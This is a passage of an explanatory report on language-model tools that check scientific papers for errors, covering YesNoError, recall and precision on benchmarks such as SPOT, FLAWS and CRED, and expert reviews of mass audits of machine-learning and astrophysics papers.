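YesNoError analysed more than 37,000 papers in its first two months. Matt Schlicht founded it, according to CoinDesk, to audit old and new papers for everything from arithmetic mistakes to deliberate falsification. Like many in the Black Spatula group, Schlicht used o1. According to heise online, several agents in YesNoError's proprietary system examine a paper in parallel, each looking for a particular type of error, such as a miscalculation. The language model then combines their findings into one report.

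The project had its own cryptocurrency, YNE. According to Chain Stories' *How I built a multi million dollar startup in 24 hours* (2025), Schlicht built the platform in 24 hours, and the token's trading volume passed $150 million on the first day. Trading volume counts every sale between holders, so it doesn't measure how much money the project had available.

The token was also meant to let holders request priority audits of particular papers. They could choose research they depend on, but equally research by a rival or on a subject they dislike. The resulting list of errors would partly reflect what holders wanted checked, so nobody could use it to estimate how common errors are in a field.

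YesNoError also planned to use tokens to pay people to check the errors it flagged. It was working with ResearchHub, a publishing platform that rewards researchers in cryptocurrency for tasks such as reviewing papers, and wanted to use the same mechanism. Payment may attract more reviewers, but they still need to know the field, and paying per verdict could encourage them to rush.

YesNoError's *Eliminate errors in scientific papers*, a web page whose newest entries date from February 2025, reports that the system processed 40,318 papers at an average of 30 seconds and 30 cents each, for a total cost of about $12,000. It flagged 3,544 issues in 1,333 of the papers (3.3%).

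| Type of flag | Papers | Share of flagged papers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,256 | 94% |
| Discrepancy | 532 | 40% |
| Methodology | 389 | 29% |
| Interpretation | 241 | 18% |
| Mathematics | 180 | 14% |
| Figures | 17 | 1% |

Most of the flagged papers had a complaint about their writing, and fewer than one in seven had a complaint about their mathematics. None of the five reports at the top of the list is about a wrong calculation. One is a complaint that "exendin-4" is misspelled. Another is that an experiment on mice lacked a particular control group, which may be a fair criticism but does not mean the paper contains an error.

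A third report flags leftover LaTeX code around the trademark sign in the name of a diet cola. The code probably came from converting the PDF to text, in which case readers of the published article never saw it. In another paper, the drug name "NLY01" appears in places as "NLYO1", with a letter O instead of a zero, which could also be a conversion error. When a checker works from a converted copy, someone needs to compare its flags with the original.

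The page also contains a mismatch that is hard to classify. Its breakdown by source adds up to 43,692 papers, 3,374 more than the number processed. The extra papers may have been waiting for analysis, or one of the totals may be wrong. A screening tool could reasonably flag the difference, but only YesNoError could explain it.

heise online notes that people had yet to check most of the errors on YesNoError's list. Until they do, 1,333 is a count of papers with allegations against them, and it says little about precision or about how many of the other 38,985 papers were sound.

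### What a language model adds to statcheck, and what it loses

The kitchenware paper gave the dose per kilogram, the body weight and their product in ordinary prose, with units. A person could write a rule to check that one sentence, but the next paper would phrase its calculation differently. A language model can instead work out from the wording which numbers belong together and what operation connects them. It can also compare a caption with a plot, or a conclusion with the results, where there is nothing to recompute.

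Language models often return different flags when they read the same file again, whereas statcheck always returns the same ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* reports that models rarely found the same errors again across eight independent runs. A document that gets no flags in one run might therefore get several in the next. Pooling the flags from several runs would find more of the errors, but it would also produce more false alarms for someone to read.

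A rule-based program's mistakes are also easier to catalogue than a language model's. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* names the handling of corrected p-values as a specific flaw, so readers can check for a correction before believing a flag. Developers can trace a false alarm to the line of code that produced it, which they can't do with a language model. Newman suspected that a language-model checker might work better in some fields than in others, or that one researcher's writing style might set off many false alarms. A project would have to verify many flags to discover such patterns, and repeat at least some of that work whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

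The two approaches can work together. A language model could find the 7,000, the 60 and the 42,000 and identify the intended calculation, and an ordinary program could then do the multiplication. The program would multiply the same way every time, but the model could still pick the wrong numbers.

### Authors' reputations

Like statcheck's developers, Newman and the volunteers saw the value of checking papers before publication, and most of them favoured it, but the difficulty was getting authors to do it. One volunteer asked what would make a health researcher add another step to an already tedious submission process. Newman's friend Sam Schillace, a co-founder of Google Docs, suggested giving authors the tool and announcing that in six months the project would begin publishing a report card on every new paper. Authors could then avoid embarrassment by checking their papers first.

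That proposal depends on a low false-positive rate, as Newman acknowledged. Otherwise authors would have to dispute false flags in public, much as psychologists did when statcheck's reports appeared on PubPeer in 2016. Newman compared the danger to that of software that claims to detect AI-written essays, which has led to false accusations against students. A disclaimer that people must verify every flag helps only if readers heed it. False positives remain a concern with better models. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes an expert rejecting alleged errors from an audit that used a 2026 model.

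Correct flags can also mislead. Newman expected that people would use minor errors to discredit politically inconvenient results, or mistake an honest slip for fraud. Kaurov and Oreskes (2025), in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, predict that a comprehensive audit would uncover some outright fraud and a much larger number of ordinary mistakes. Publishing both in one list without distinguishing them would make the ordinary mistakes look like fraud.

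The argument for searching published papers is that their errors otherwise go uncorrected. The spatula scare had already reached the public when the correction appeared. But people can agree that a number is wrong and still disagree about what that means for the paper. Liu and colleagues corrected the kitchenware paper twice and stood by their conclusions, while the reader who prompted the second correction still thinks the journal should have retracted it.

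### The two projects by late 2026

In May 2026 the Black Spatula Project's website still listed o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.5 as suggested models for its volunteers, though much stronger models had replaced all three. Neither project has attracted recent press coverage, and it is unclear whether either was still screening papers in late 2026.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the lowest price of detecting half the errors in their tests with language models fell roughly ninetyfold in a year. Authors have also begun to check their own drafts with AI models, as the Black Spatula volunteers hoped they would. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now do this before posting their drafts, and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes.

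## 2025 to 2026: benchmarks measure what language-model checkers find and miss

Neither the Black Spatula Project nor YesNoError could tell what share of errors its models missed, because nobody knew how many errors the papers contained. Benchmarks avoid this problem by testing a checker on papers with known errors. Precision is harder to measure this way, because a flag that matches none of the known errors may still be correct.

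The benchmarks test checkers on known errors, which either authors admitted or researchers planted. The best recall was 21% on a benchmark from May 2025 and 99% on one from September 2026. Models improved a great deal between those dates, but the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of errors and score them differently.

### Errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced the SPOT benchmark in May 2025. SPOT contains 91 errors from 83 papers that had been withdrawn by their authors or criticised by readers on PubPeer. The researchers used a language model to discard comments that were vague or uncheckable from the paper alone. They kept only recent papers, which models were less likely to have seen in training, and only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Those authors had published corrections for 59 errors and retracted papers over the other 32.

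Of the 91 errors, 37 are wrong equations or proofs, 27 are reused or manipulated images, and 18 are values that don't match between text, tables and figures. The other nine concern statistics, materials or experimental setup.

Each model received the full text and images of a paper and a prompt to list every error with its location. A reported error counted as correct if its location matched that of a known error and a second model, GPT-4.1, classified the two descriptions as having the same meaning. Every other reported error counted as a false alarm.

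OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% of the errors, and no other model found more than 6%. All ten models are well over a year old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but how the researchers counted false alarms still matters for interpreting newer results.

The percentages imply that o3 raised roughly 300 flags on the 83 papers and that fewer than 20 matched a known error. The scoring rule treats the other 280 as wrong. If even one in ten of those was a real error that nobody had reported, precision would be about 15% instead of 6%. The researchers accept that this could happen but call it highly unlikely, because they saw little sign of it when experts in mathematics and materials science reviewed some of the models' output. The experts found misunderstandings typical of students, and the models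 struggled with very long documents and with calculations whose steps the paper left out. Case studies in two fields are weak evidence for a benchmark that covers ten. The researchers advise anyone who doubts that the list of errors is complete to look at recall instead.

*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) gives an idea of how much the scoring rule matters. The test set was 245 withdrawn papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, whose authors had named a specific error when they withdrew them. A model could report up to five problems per paper, and it scored a hit if two language models both judged that one of those problems was the error the author had named. o3 was again the best, with hits on 48.2% of the papers when it read them as PDFs, at about 6 cents per paper.

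The judges also assessed every flag on its merits, whether or not the author had mentioned the problem. They accepted 350 of o3's roughly 1,180 flags, a precision of 30%. SPOT's rule would have counted only the roughly 118 flags that matched a problem the author had mentioned, a precision of 10%.

The higher figure is uncertain. One of the two judges, o3, was grading its own flags, and Zhang and Abernethy noticed that the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was lenient. In one case, a checker had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the author had withdrawn the paper over an error in equation 13. Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. Requiring both judges to agree filters out some of these mistakes, but no human expert checked the result.

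In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hit rate depended on the file format. The model reported no problems in 65% of the PDFs and scored hits on only 11% of them. When it received the LaTeX source instead, its hit rate rose to 24%.

Newer models do better on SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any special reviewing software, found more than half of 29 SPOT equation and proof errors, which came from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. On the 48 SPOT errors that do not depend on figures, o3's recall was 34.7%. This is a fairer baseline than o3's overall 21.1%, because o3 was much better at equations than at anything else. Recall therefore rose from about 35% to over 50% in less than a year, though the two sets of errors still differ.

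### Errors that researchers planted

Usable errors that authors have admitted are scarce. SPOT had more than 27,000 specific comments after its first filter and ended up with 91 errors. Planting errors is much faster, and researchers then know exactly where each one is.

For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite passages in papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. They filtered out trivial changes and kept 713 errors. They chose peer-reviewed papers to reduce the chance that a model would be marked wrong for flagging a genuine mistake in the original.

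The tested model returned a ranked list of suspicious passages. It succeeded if the altered passage was in the top three, or in the top ten under a looser rule.

| Model | Found within three guesses | Found within ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

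GPT-5 roughly doubled its recall when it was allowed ten guesses instead of three. A person reading the passages would therefore find fewer errors per passage in the extra seven than in the first three. The benchmark can't measure precision, because each paper has only one planted error and most of the ten passages must be somewhere else.

Xi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 13 papers. GPT-4 did poorly at finding planted flaws when asked to review a paper, but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. A low score may therefore partly reflect the prompt.

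For *SciReview*, a benchmark from ICML 2026, human experts add a few conceptual mistakes to each research text, which another expert wrote. The mistakes look plausible in context but have serious consequences. The researchers tested the mistakes on several frontier models to sort them by difficulty, and scored three models in five ways. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, finding 62% of the errors on average, but it scored 10% when a single false alarm was enough to fail a run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

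The 52-point gap means that most of GPT-5.4's finds came in runs that also contained at least one false alarm. The strict score matters most when flags go straight to the public, as statcheck's reports did on PubPeer. A checker has far more chances to raise a false alarm in a 300-page system card than in a short research text, so hardly any checker could pass the strict test on a whole card.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. Different systems miss different errors, so running several of them raises recall, although Litvak did not measure false alarms.

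No system found the remaining seven errors, all of which Litvak had introduced by deleting information from the paper. A deletion may leave no contradiction in the text, in which case a checker has to know what the paper should have contained. A developer who leaves an unfavourable test out of a system card creates the same problem.

### Recall near 99%

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, economists at the University of Zurich, reported the 99% figure in September 2026. Between January and April that year, their project used AI to produce 1,000 papers evaluating taxes, subsidies, laws and other policies. Paying experts to review them all would have cost too much, so they tested whether language models could do it. They wrote CRED, a codebook of errors that such papers can contain, and built a benchmark based on it. They have tested 80 combinations of models and settings on the benchmark.

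The first reasoning models, released about eighteen months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July a model listed as Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. This is stronger evidence of progress than a comparison between benchmarks, because the researchers used the same codebook and scoring method for old and new models. The lowest price for finding 20% of the errors fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months, faster than the price for finding a larger share. Combinations of models, most of them with freely available weights, were among the best value.

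However, the 99% applies to papers with one known error each. Recall was lower when a paper contained several errors, possibly because a model searches less thoroughly after finding a serious one. The tests with two errors do not yet include all the newest models. The lower recall matters for system cards because a long card may well contain several mistakes, and the easiest to find may not be the one its developer would most want to know about.

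Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision by having an expert, Bente Presse, judge whether flags from Codex 5.5 were correct. Codex 5.5 had the highest recall when they selected it. The 99% recall figure comes from a different checker, Codex 5.6 Sol, so the two results should not be combined.

A second result near 99% followed in October 2026, in a preprint on the medical server medRxiv from a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. Гоменюк (2026) described the research in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, an article for the Russian science magazine N + 1. The team gave 15 language models two sets of clinical trial reports. The first set came from an experiment published in 2008, in which 607 human reviewers assessed three manuscripts without knowing that researchers had planted errors in them.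 The second set contained randomised trials from 2026 with the same 14 types of error.

The human reviewers had found about 27% of the errors. According to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, the weakest model found 53% and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% overall and up to 99% in the newer papers. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%. The 99% in N + 1's headline is therefore the best result on one of the two sets. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript on average.

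The newer papers make it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers from discussions of the 2008 experiment. The grading is a possible weakness because the two models that compared each review with the answer key, Fable 5 and Opus 5, were made by Anthropic, as was the winning model. The judges did not know which model had written each review, and the fixed key left limited room for favouritism, but human graders would have removed the doubt.

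The comparison with people also needs care, because the 2008 reviewers did not know about the planted errors, and a referee usually has to judge whether a study is new and important as well as check it for mistakes. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment of this kind in which reviewers found an average of three of nine planted errors, and nearly a quarter of the reviewers found at most one. These results show that ordinary peer review misses many errors. They are weaker evidence of what a person could find if told specifically to look for mistakes and given several hours.

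### Why the scores do not form a single trend

The table shows the best recall on each benchmark and the conditions under which the researchers measured it.

| Benchmark | Source of the errors | Scoring conditions | Best recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, 2025 | Admitted by authors | Location and description must match | 21.1% (o3) |
| Withdrawn papers, 2025 | Admitted by authors | Up to five flags per paper | 50.6% (o3, from LaTeX) |
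| FLAWS, 2025 | Planted by language models | Up to ten passages per paper | 39.1% (GPT-5) |
| SciReview, 2026 | Planted by experts | False alarms ignored | 62% (GPT-5.4) |
| CRED, 2026 | Error types from a codebook | One known error per paper | 99% (Codex 5.6 Sol) |
| Clinical trials, 2026 | Planted, 14 types | Compared with a fixed answer key | 96% (Opus 5.5) |
| Psychology papers, 2026 | Planted, ten per paper | False alarms not measured | 71% |

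o3 appears twice, with scores of 21.1% and 50.6%, so less than half of the higher score would remain if someone moved the same model from one benchmark to the other. Some of the difference comes from the subject matter, since the withdrawn papers are mainly mathematics and physics, while more than a quarter of SPOT's errors are reused or manipulated images. Most of the 2026 results also come from models that did not exist when researchers built the earlier benchmarks.

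Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. Someone who changes a passage usually leaves the rest of the paper as it was, so the old text contradicts the new. A natural conceptual mistake often runs through the whole paper because the author believed it from the beginning. But planted errors are not always easy to find. SciReview tested its planted errors against frontier models, and FLAWS discarded trivial ones.

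The contradiction that a planted error leaves behind is less of a drawback for system cards. Many of their internal inconsistencies probably arise when a late edit changes one copy of a number but misses another, and planting an error in one of two copies imitates this fairly well.

Collections of natural errors are also biased. SPOT contains only errors that a reader or author noticed and that the author admitted. Errors that nobody has noticed may be harder to find, and recall on SPOT does not measure how often checkers find them.

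*sciwrite-lint* (2026) shows how much a tool's results on planted errors can differ from its results in use. The paper inserted 68 faulty citations and broken cross-references into 30 real papers, and its tool found 67 of them without a false alarm. The full tool was then run on the papers as published and produced 1,755 findings on the 27 it could process, about 65 per paper. A language model judged the top findings for each paper, 379 in total, and considered 14% correct, 60% false and 26% uncertain.

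Most of the false alarms came from the part of the tool that searched databases for cited works, which it often failed to find because the PDFs lacked standard identifiers. The fixed checks on the text itself, the only part the planted errors had tested, still produced almost no false alarms. A benchmark for system cards would need planted errors of every kind the screen looks for and a separate count of false alarms on real cards.

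Benchmarks can count false alarms by including papers without planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a clean copy of each paper and three copies with four planted errors each. A flag on the clean copy is probably a false alarm, though the original paper may contain a mistake of its own. The planted errors cover general issues, mathematics, numbers and citations, and are subtle, clear or blatant. Spreading the twelve errors over three copies keeps the number in each copy closer to that in a typical paper. The researchers warn that the mix of errors may not match what occurs naturally.

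The answer key can also be wrong. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a manual check of 40 of its planted errors, in which 33 were judged valid, two not really errors and five ambiguous. A checker that flagged only the 33 valid errors would have scored 82.5% on this sample. The problems were concentrated among small numerical changes and claims about experimental results, which are the changes someone would want to plant in a system card to test a checker. For instance, changing 71.2% to 71.3% in one sentence creates a contradiction only if the card gives the unrounded figure for the same run elsewhere.

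### Confidence scores and repeated runs

Newman's hypothetical tool, which flags an error only when certain, would save people most of the checking, but it requires a model whose confidence reliably indicates how likely it is to be right. A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the flags it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A well-calibrated screener could discard doubtful flags and perhaps accept the most confident ones without human review.

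SPOT compared six models' confidence with their success on each type of error. All six mostly gave very low confidence, even though o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors within four runs. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott concluded in September 2026 that later models' confidence scores were still too unreliable for deciding when a person can skip the check. A model can have both high recall and poor calibration, since it may flag nearly every real error while its confidence scores fail to separate those flags from false ones. A screen may still use confidence scores to order the flags for human review.

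Running a checker again is another way to test its flags. If a model reports the same error in several independent runs, the flag may deserve more trust. The SPOT results make it possible to estimate how much one run of o3 differed from the next. Pooled over all 91 errors, one run found 18.4% and four runs together found 37.8%. If all four runs had found the same errors, the combined figure would have stayed at 18.4%. If each run had found a random 18.4%, it would have been:

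1 − (1 − 0.184)⁴ ≈ 56%

The real figure is about halfway between the two. Some errors were easier for o3 to find and tended to come up again, but much of what it reported still depended on chance. Repeating the run also takes a lot of human time. At about 300 flags per run, four runs would give people up to 1,200 flags to check to find 34 real errors. Dropping flags that appeared only once would shorten the list but also lose errors that o3 found by luck.

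Recent models still vary between runs. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-written reviews of papers for ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of the papers. Flags on simple numerical contradictions may be more stable, because they require less judgement than scoring a whole paper. Anyone relying on a screen would need to test this by running it several times on the same card.

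### Tables and plots

The highest scores are weak evidence of how well a checker finds the mismatches between text, tables and plots that matter most in a system card. The clinical benchmark tests whether a model recognises flaws such as biased assignment of patients to groups. CRED covers errors in the evaluation of policies. SciReview's rules exclude trivial lookup mistakes and errors that break the internal coherence of the text, which together make up most of what an error screen for system cards would look for.

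Checking a sentence against a table should be easier than judging a research method, because the answer is in the document and the checker needs little outside knowledge. But the checker has to find the right pair of numbers among thousands and notice any difference in model version or settings. SPOT has only 18 mismatches between text, tables and figures. Its papers average about 13,000 tokens (units of text, usually a little shorter than a word), which is far shorter than a 300-page card.

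*PRISMM-Bench* (Selch and Hou, 2025) collects 384 inconsistencies that human reviewers pointed out in 353 scientific papers. They involve text, figures, tables and equations, so they resemble errors in system cards more closely than those in most benchmarks do. The benchmark tests whether a model can detect, explain and correct each inconsistency. The 21 models tested scored between 27.8% and 53.9%. They included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Answering a question about a known inconsistency is easier than finding it in a whole paper without a hint.

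In November 2026, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested the harder task in *When Figures Disagree with Text*. They asked six models to review 31 complete papers from that collection, without telling the models that each paper contained a contradiction between a figure and the text. They then gave the models more help in steps.

| What the model received | Contradictions found |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0% |
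| Page images, with the model choosing which figures to check | 4.8% |
| Page images, with the relevant figure named | 15.8% |

The first result is unsurprising because it concerns contradictions visible only in the image. When the models chose which figures to check, they started with those most central to the paper and rarely found the problem. Telling them which figure to check more than tripled the score, but they still missed about five in six contradictions. With only 31 papers, the percentages are imprecise, but even a large error would leave them far below the scores for methodological flaws.

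*M2-Verify* (2026) tests a simpler version of the task on a much larger scale. It has more than 469,000 combinations of a figure, a caption and a claim from papers in 16 fields, and the model must decide whether the claim is consistent with the figure. The 12 models tested had severe difficulty, especially when the researchers altered the images in complex ways. More training on examples of the task helped, so the weakness may not last.

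Until then, prompting a model to find errors in the whole card will probably miss most mistakes that appear only in a plot. Sending each plot separately, with the sentences that describe it, would at least mean the model doesn't have to choose which parts to compare. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that this would find several times as many contradictions but still leave most of them for a person to find by comparing the plots with the text.

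## 2025 to 2026: mass audits of published papers and what experts made of them

Benchmarks measure how often a checker finds known errors. In an audit, the checker runs on published papers whose errors nobody has listed, and experts judge whether its flags are right. Such audits became more common in 2026. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents were finding faults in decades-old papers and in reference databases. The audit most relevant to system cards covers machine-learning papers, which also describe models, report test scores in tables and plots, and discuss those scores in the text.

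### 2,500 machine-learning papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers: 1,600 from the conference ICLR (2018 to 2025), 500 from the conference NeurIPS (2021 to 2025) and 400 from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (2022 to 2025). They told the checker to report only objective mistakes, which have a clear right or wrong answer, such as miscalculations, incorrect formulas, contradictions, and claims that do not match the reported results. They told it to ignore typos, writing quality, novelty and the choice of experiments.

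A first model reads the paper and lists alleged mistakes. A second model rechecks each one and removes those it classifies as false alarms. It also marks a mistake as substantive if it could change a result, alter the interpretation of the findings or confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious. An invalid proof usually counts as substantive, but a wrong cross-reference does not. A smaller model then sorts the mistakes into four categories, and a final step proposes corrections. Checking a paper cost less than 50 cents.

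On average, the checker flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper. It flagged at least one in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers (99.2%).

| Category | Typical mistake | Share of flags | Recall on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas and proofs | Wrong derivative, invalid step | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Text | Wrong definition or explanation | 31.4% | 55.9% |
| Tables and figures | Wrong sum or caption, mismatch with the text | 9.3% | 61.9% |
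| Cross-references | Pointer to the wrong figure or equation | 5.3% | 53.8% |
| All | | 100% | 60.0% |

More than half of the flags concern formulas and proofs, which system cards rarely contain. Flags about tables and figures or about cross-references most resemble the internal inconsistencies of a card. These two categories make up 14.6% of the flags, or about 0.7 per paper.

The recall figures come from a separate test on five papers that members of the team had written. They made three altered copies of each paper and planted six errors in each copy, 90 in total. Some errors were simple miscalculations, and others required knowledge of advanced mathematics. The team ran the checker three times on every copy, and it found 60.0% of the errors on average.

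Recall was lowest for cross-reference errors, although checking a cross-reference takes little expertise. One of the published papers discussed Figures 7(a) to 7(d), but Figure 7 had no such parts and the paragraph was about Figure 2. A rule-based check that compares every reference with a list of the figures would always catch this mistake, but it would miss a reference to the wrong figure if that figure existed.

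### Who confirmed the flags

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues randomly sampled 60 papers with at least one substantive flag and divided them among themselves. They judged 263 of the 316 flags in these papers to be real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%.

The people who built the checker therefore also decided whether it was right. They may have judged unclear cases in its favor, and the study does not report asking the 60 papers' authors for their view. Bianchi and colleagues do publish convincing reasoning for several flags. For one, the reviewer constructed a counterexample showing that a theorem is false as stated. Independent experts could still have resolved the doubt about the other flags.

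The 83.2% precision also comes only from papers with a substantive flag, about 27% of the 2,500, so it does not directly cover the rest. Precision on the remaining papers could be higher, because minor errors such as a wrong figure number are easier to confirm than a flaw in a proof. It could also be lower if papers with substantive flags tend to be more careless, because the others would then have fewer real errors and a larger share of their flags could be false.

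The checker flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper, which Bianchi and colleagues report as the number of mistakes the papers contain. If 83.2% of all flags were right, the checker would have found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If it also found 60% of natural errors, the same share as it found of planted ones, the average paper would contain about 6.5. Either assumption could be wrong, but a typical paper from a leading machine-learning venue probably contains several mistakes after peer review.

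Most of the mistakes are small. The reviewers labelled 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, and the checker labelled 76. They agreed on 62 of the 100 that at least one of them labelled substantive. The human reviewers also disagreed among themselves about what counts as substantive, so the team advises caution with these numbers. The same uncertain judgement affects the share of papers with at least one substantive flag, which ranged from 23.8% at ICLR to 36.0% at the journal.

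The number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices do not fully explain this, since the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. But the team did not report precision for each year, so part of the rise could be false alarms.

### What the flags looked like

The example closest to a system card comes from a paper on simulated robots, which gives 500 optimisation steps per starting point in the text on page 5 but 1,000 in a table on page 10.

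Another flag used information from outside the paper. The paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million sentence pairs, and the checker put it at about 0.3 million. The checker had no access to a search engine, so it must have learned the size in training. Such knowledge is less useful for checking a system card, which mostly reports results that did not exist when the checker was trained. A checker that relies on it might even flag a correct score as too high because it exceeds the scores of systems in its training data.

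A few of the flagged errors had serious consequences. In a paper on optimal control, the authors had divided one probability distribution by another in a case where the quotient does not exist, which invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

Most of the false alarms came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. One paper clearly defined Z as a list of probabilities, but the checker flagged it, probably because other authors use that letter for something else. In another paper, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker correctly flagged the resulting formula as wrong. In a third, the checker misread the indentation of a short program and attached an "else" to the wrong "if". The reviewers found conversion errors fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanations.

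The checker also suggested fixes for 207 of a subset of 240 confirmed mistakes, and the reviewers accepted 157 of those fixes. The accepted fixes make up 75.8% of those proposed but cover only 65.4% of the mistakes. The abstract nevertheless reports "correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes". An error screen would classify this as a "summary against body" error, and readers can quickly confirm it from the three counts in the paper.

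News coverage can also present flags as errors. The headline of an article by 程 (2026) on the Chinese site ifeng, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, says that 99.2% of top papers have problems. The article itself says only that the checker flagged at least one problem in each of those papers.

### Comparing papers with their code and data

Some audits go further and compare a paper with the material behind it. 程 describes one that an American research-auditing company published in July 2026. Its AI agents tried to reproduce the results of all 168 papers presented as talks at ICML 2026. Of these, 92 made at least five claims that the agents could test. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims for 34 papers, and at least 80% for only eight.

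A failure to reproduce a claim does not show that the claim is false. Some authors had left out important files, and some code depended on software libraries that had since changed. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments. But the agents also found direct contradictions. One paper's main claimed advantage was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but in the released version 6.31% were trained, about eight times as much.

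*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes a similar but larger audit in economics, which used a language model to rerun the calculations behind 4,452 articles from five journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78%. This figure includes articles with only small differences in an appendix as well as those with differences that could affect a conclusion. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

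An AI agent with access to a paper's code can compare a reported number with the code's output. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed each other's work for twelve weeks. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Maier concludes that agents check reliably when they run the code. For a system card, usually only the developer could do this kind of audit. An outsider reading the machine-learning paper with the 0.77% claim would have found no contradiction if the paper gave that figure throughout.

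### 872 alleged errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced in a post that spread on X that an audit of astrophysics papers with Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in frequently cited work, most of them still uncorrected. Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, examined the announcement and asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to assess some of the reported errors.

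The post mentioned 150,000 papers, but the audit examined most of them only briefly or not at all.

| Depth | Papers | What the audit did |
|---|---|---|
| Index | About 150,000 | Listed the papers |
| Screening | 50,269 | Looked for signs of paper mills, leftover chatbot text, copied passages, retractions and forgotten notes such as "TODO" |
| Detailed check | 659 | Looked for errors in the content of the 200 most-cited papers and 459 more |

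The screening found very little wrong. All 872 "major errors" come from the 659 papers in the detailed check, about 1.3 per paper. The audit looked for such errors in only about one in 76 of the 50,000 papers, though a reader of the post could easily think it had done so in all of them. The focus on frequently cited papers makes sense, since their errors affect the most later work, but it also means that the result is weak evidence about astrophysics papers in general.

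The first of the 872 flags concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on how galaxies acquire heavy elements. Galaxies with more stars tend to contain a larger share of these elements, and the paper reports that its simulations reproduce how this relation changed over time. Astronomers estimate this share from a galaxy's light, using a formula called a calibration, and different calibrations give different estimates. According to the flag, the simulations agree with the observations only because the paper uses different calibrations for different periods.

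Torrey disagreed. He thought it was perhaps generous to say that the simulations match the observations, but the paper gives evidence for this and the statement is not an error. He also said the audit's proposed correction was barely readable, did not amount to a claim, and relied too heavily on a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid because of its known uncertainty. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the original claim, since he had coauthored one of the papers that criticise it.

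Two astronomers could agree on every number in that paper and still disagree about whether the simulations "match" the observations. The answer depends on how close a match researchers in the field expect and how much they trust each calibration.

Torrey also looked at the fourth flag, on a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues about modelling exploding stars. The simulations are too coarse to follow each explosion in detail, so the method adds extra momentum to the surrounding gas. According to the flag, adding it separately to each neighbouring piece of gas breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claims. This looks more like an objective error, because momentum is either conserved or not. But a checker must still understand which steps of the method the claim was meant to cover.

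Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own mistakes, which experts could identify quickly. Durrett supports using AI to correct the literature but points out that people had to spend time fixing the AI's mistakes in this audit. It is unclear whether Handmer has answered the criticism.

The objections show that someone should have checked the flags before publishing them as major errors. We can't use them to estimate how many of the 872 flags are wrong, because Torrey looked at only a few and chose papers he already knew. A random sample of 100 flags, each judged by a specialist, would give a usable estimate of precision. This would take a lot of work, since few astrophysicists know enough about all the subjects the 659 papers cover.

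### Counterexamples in mathematics

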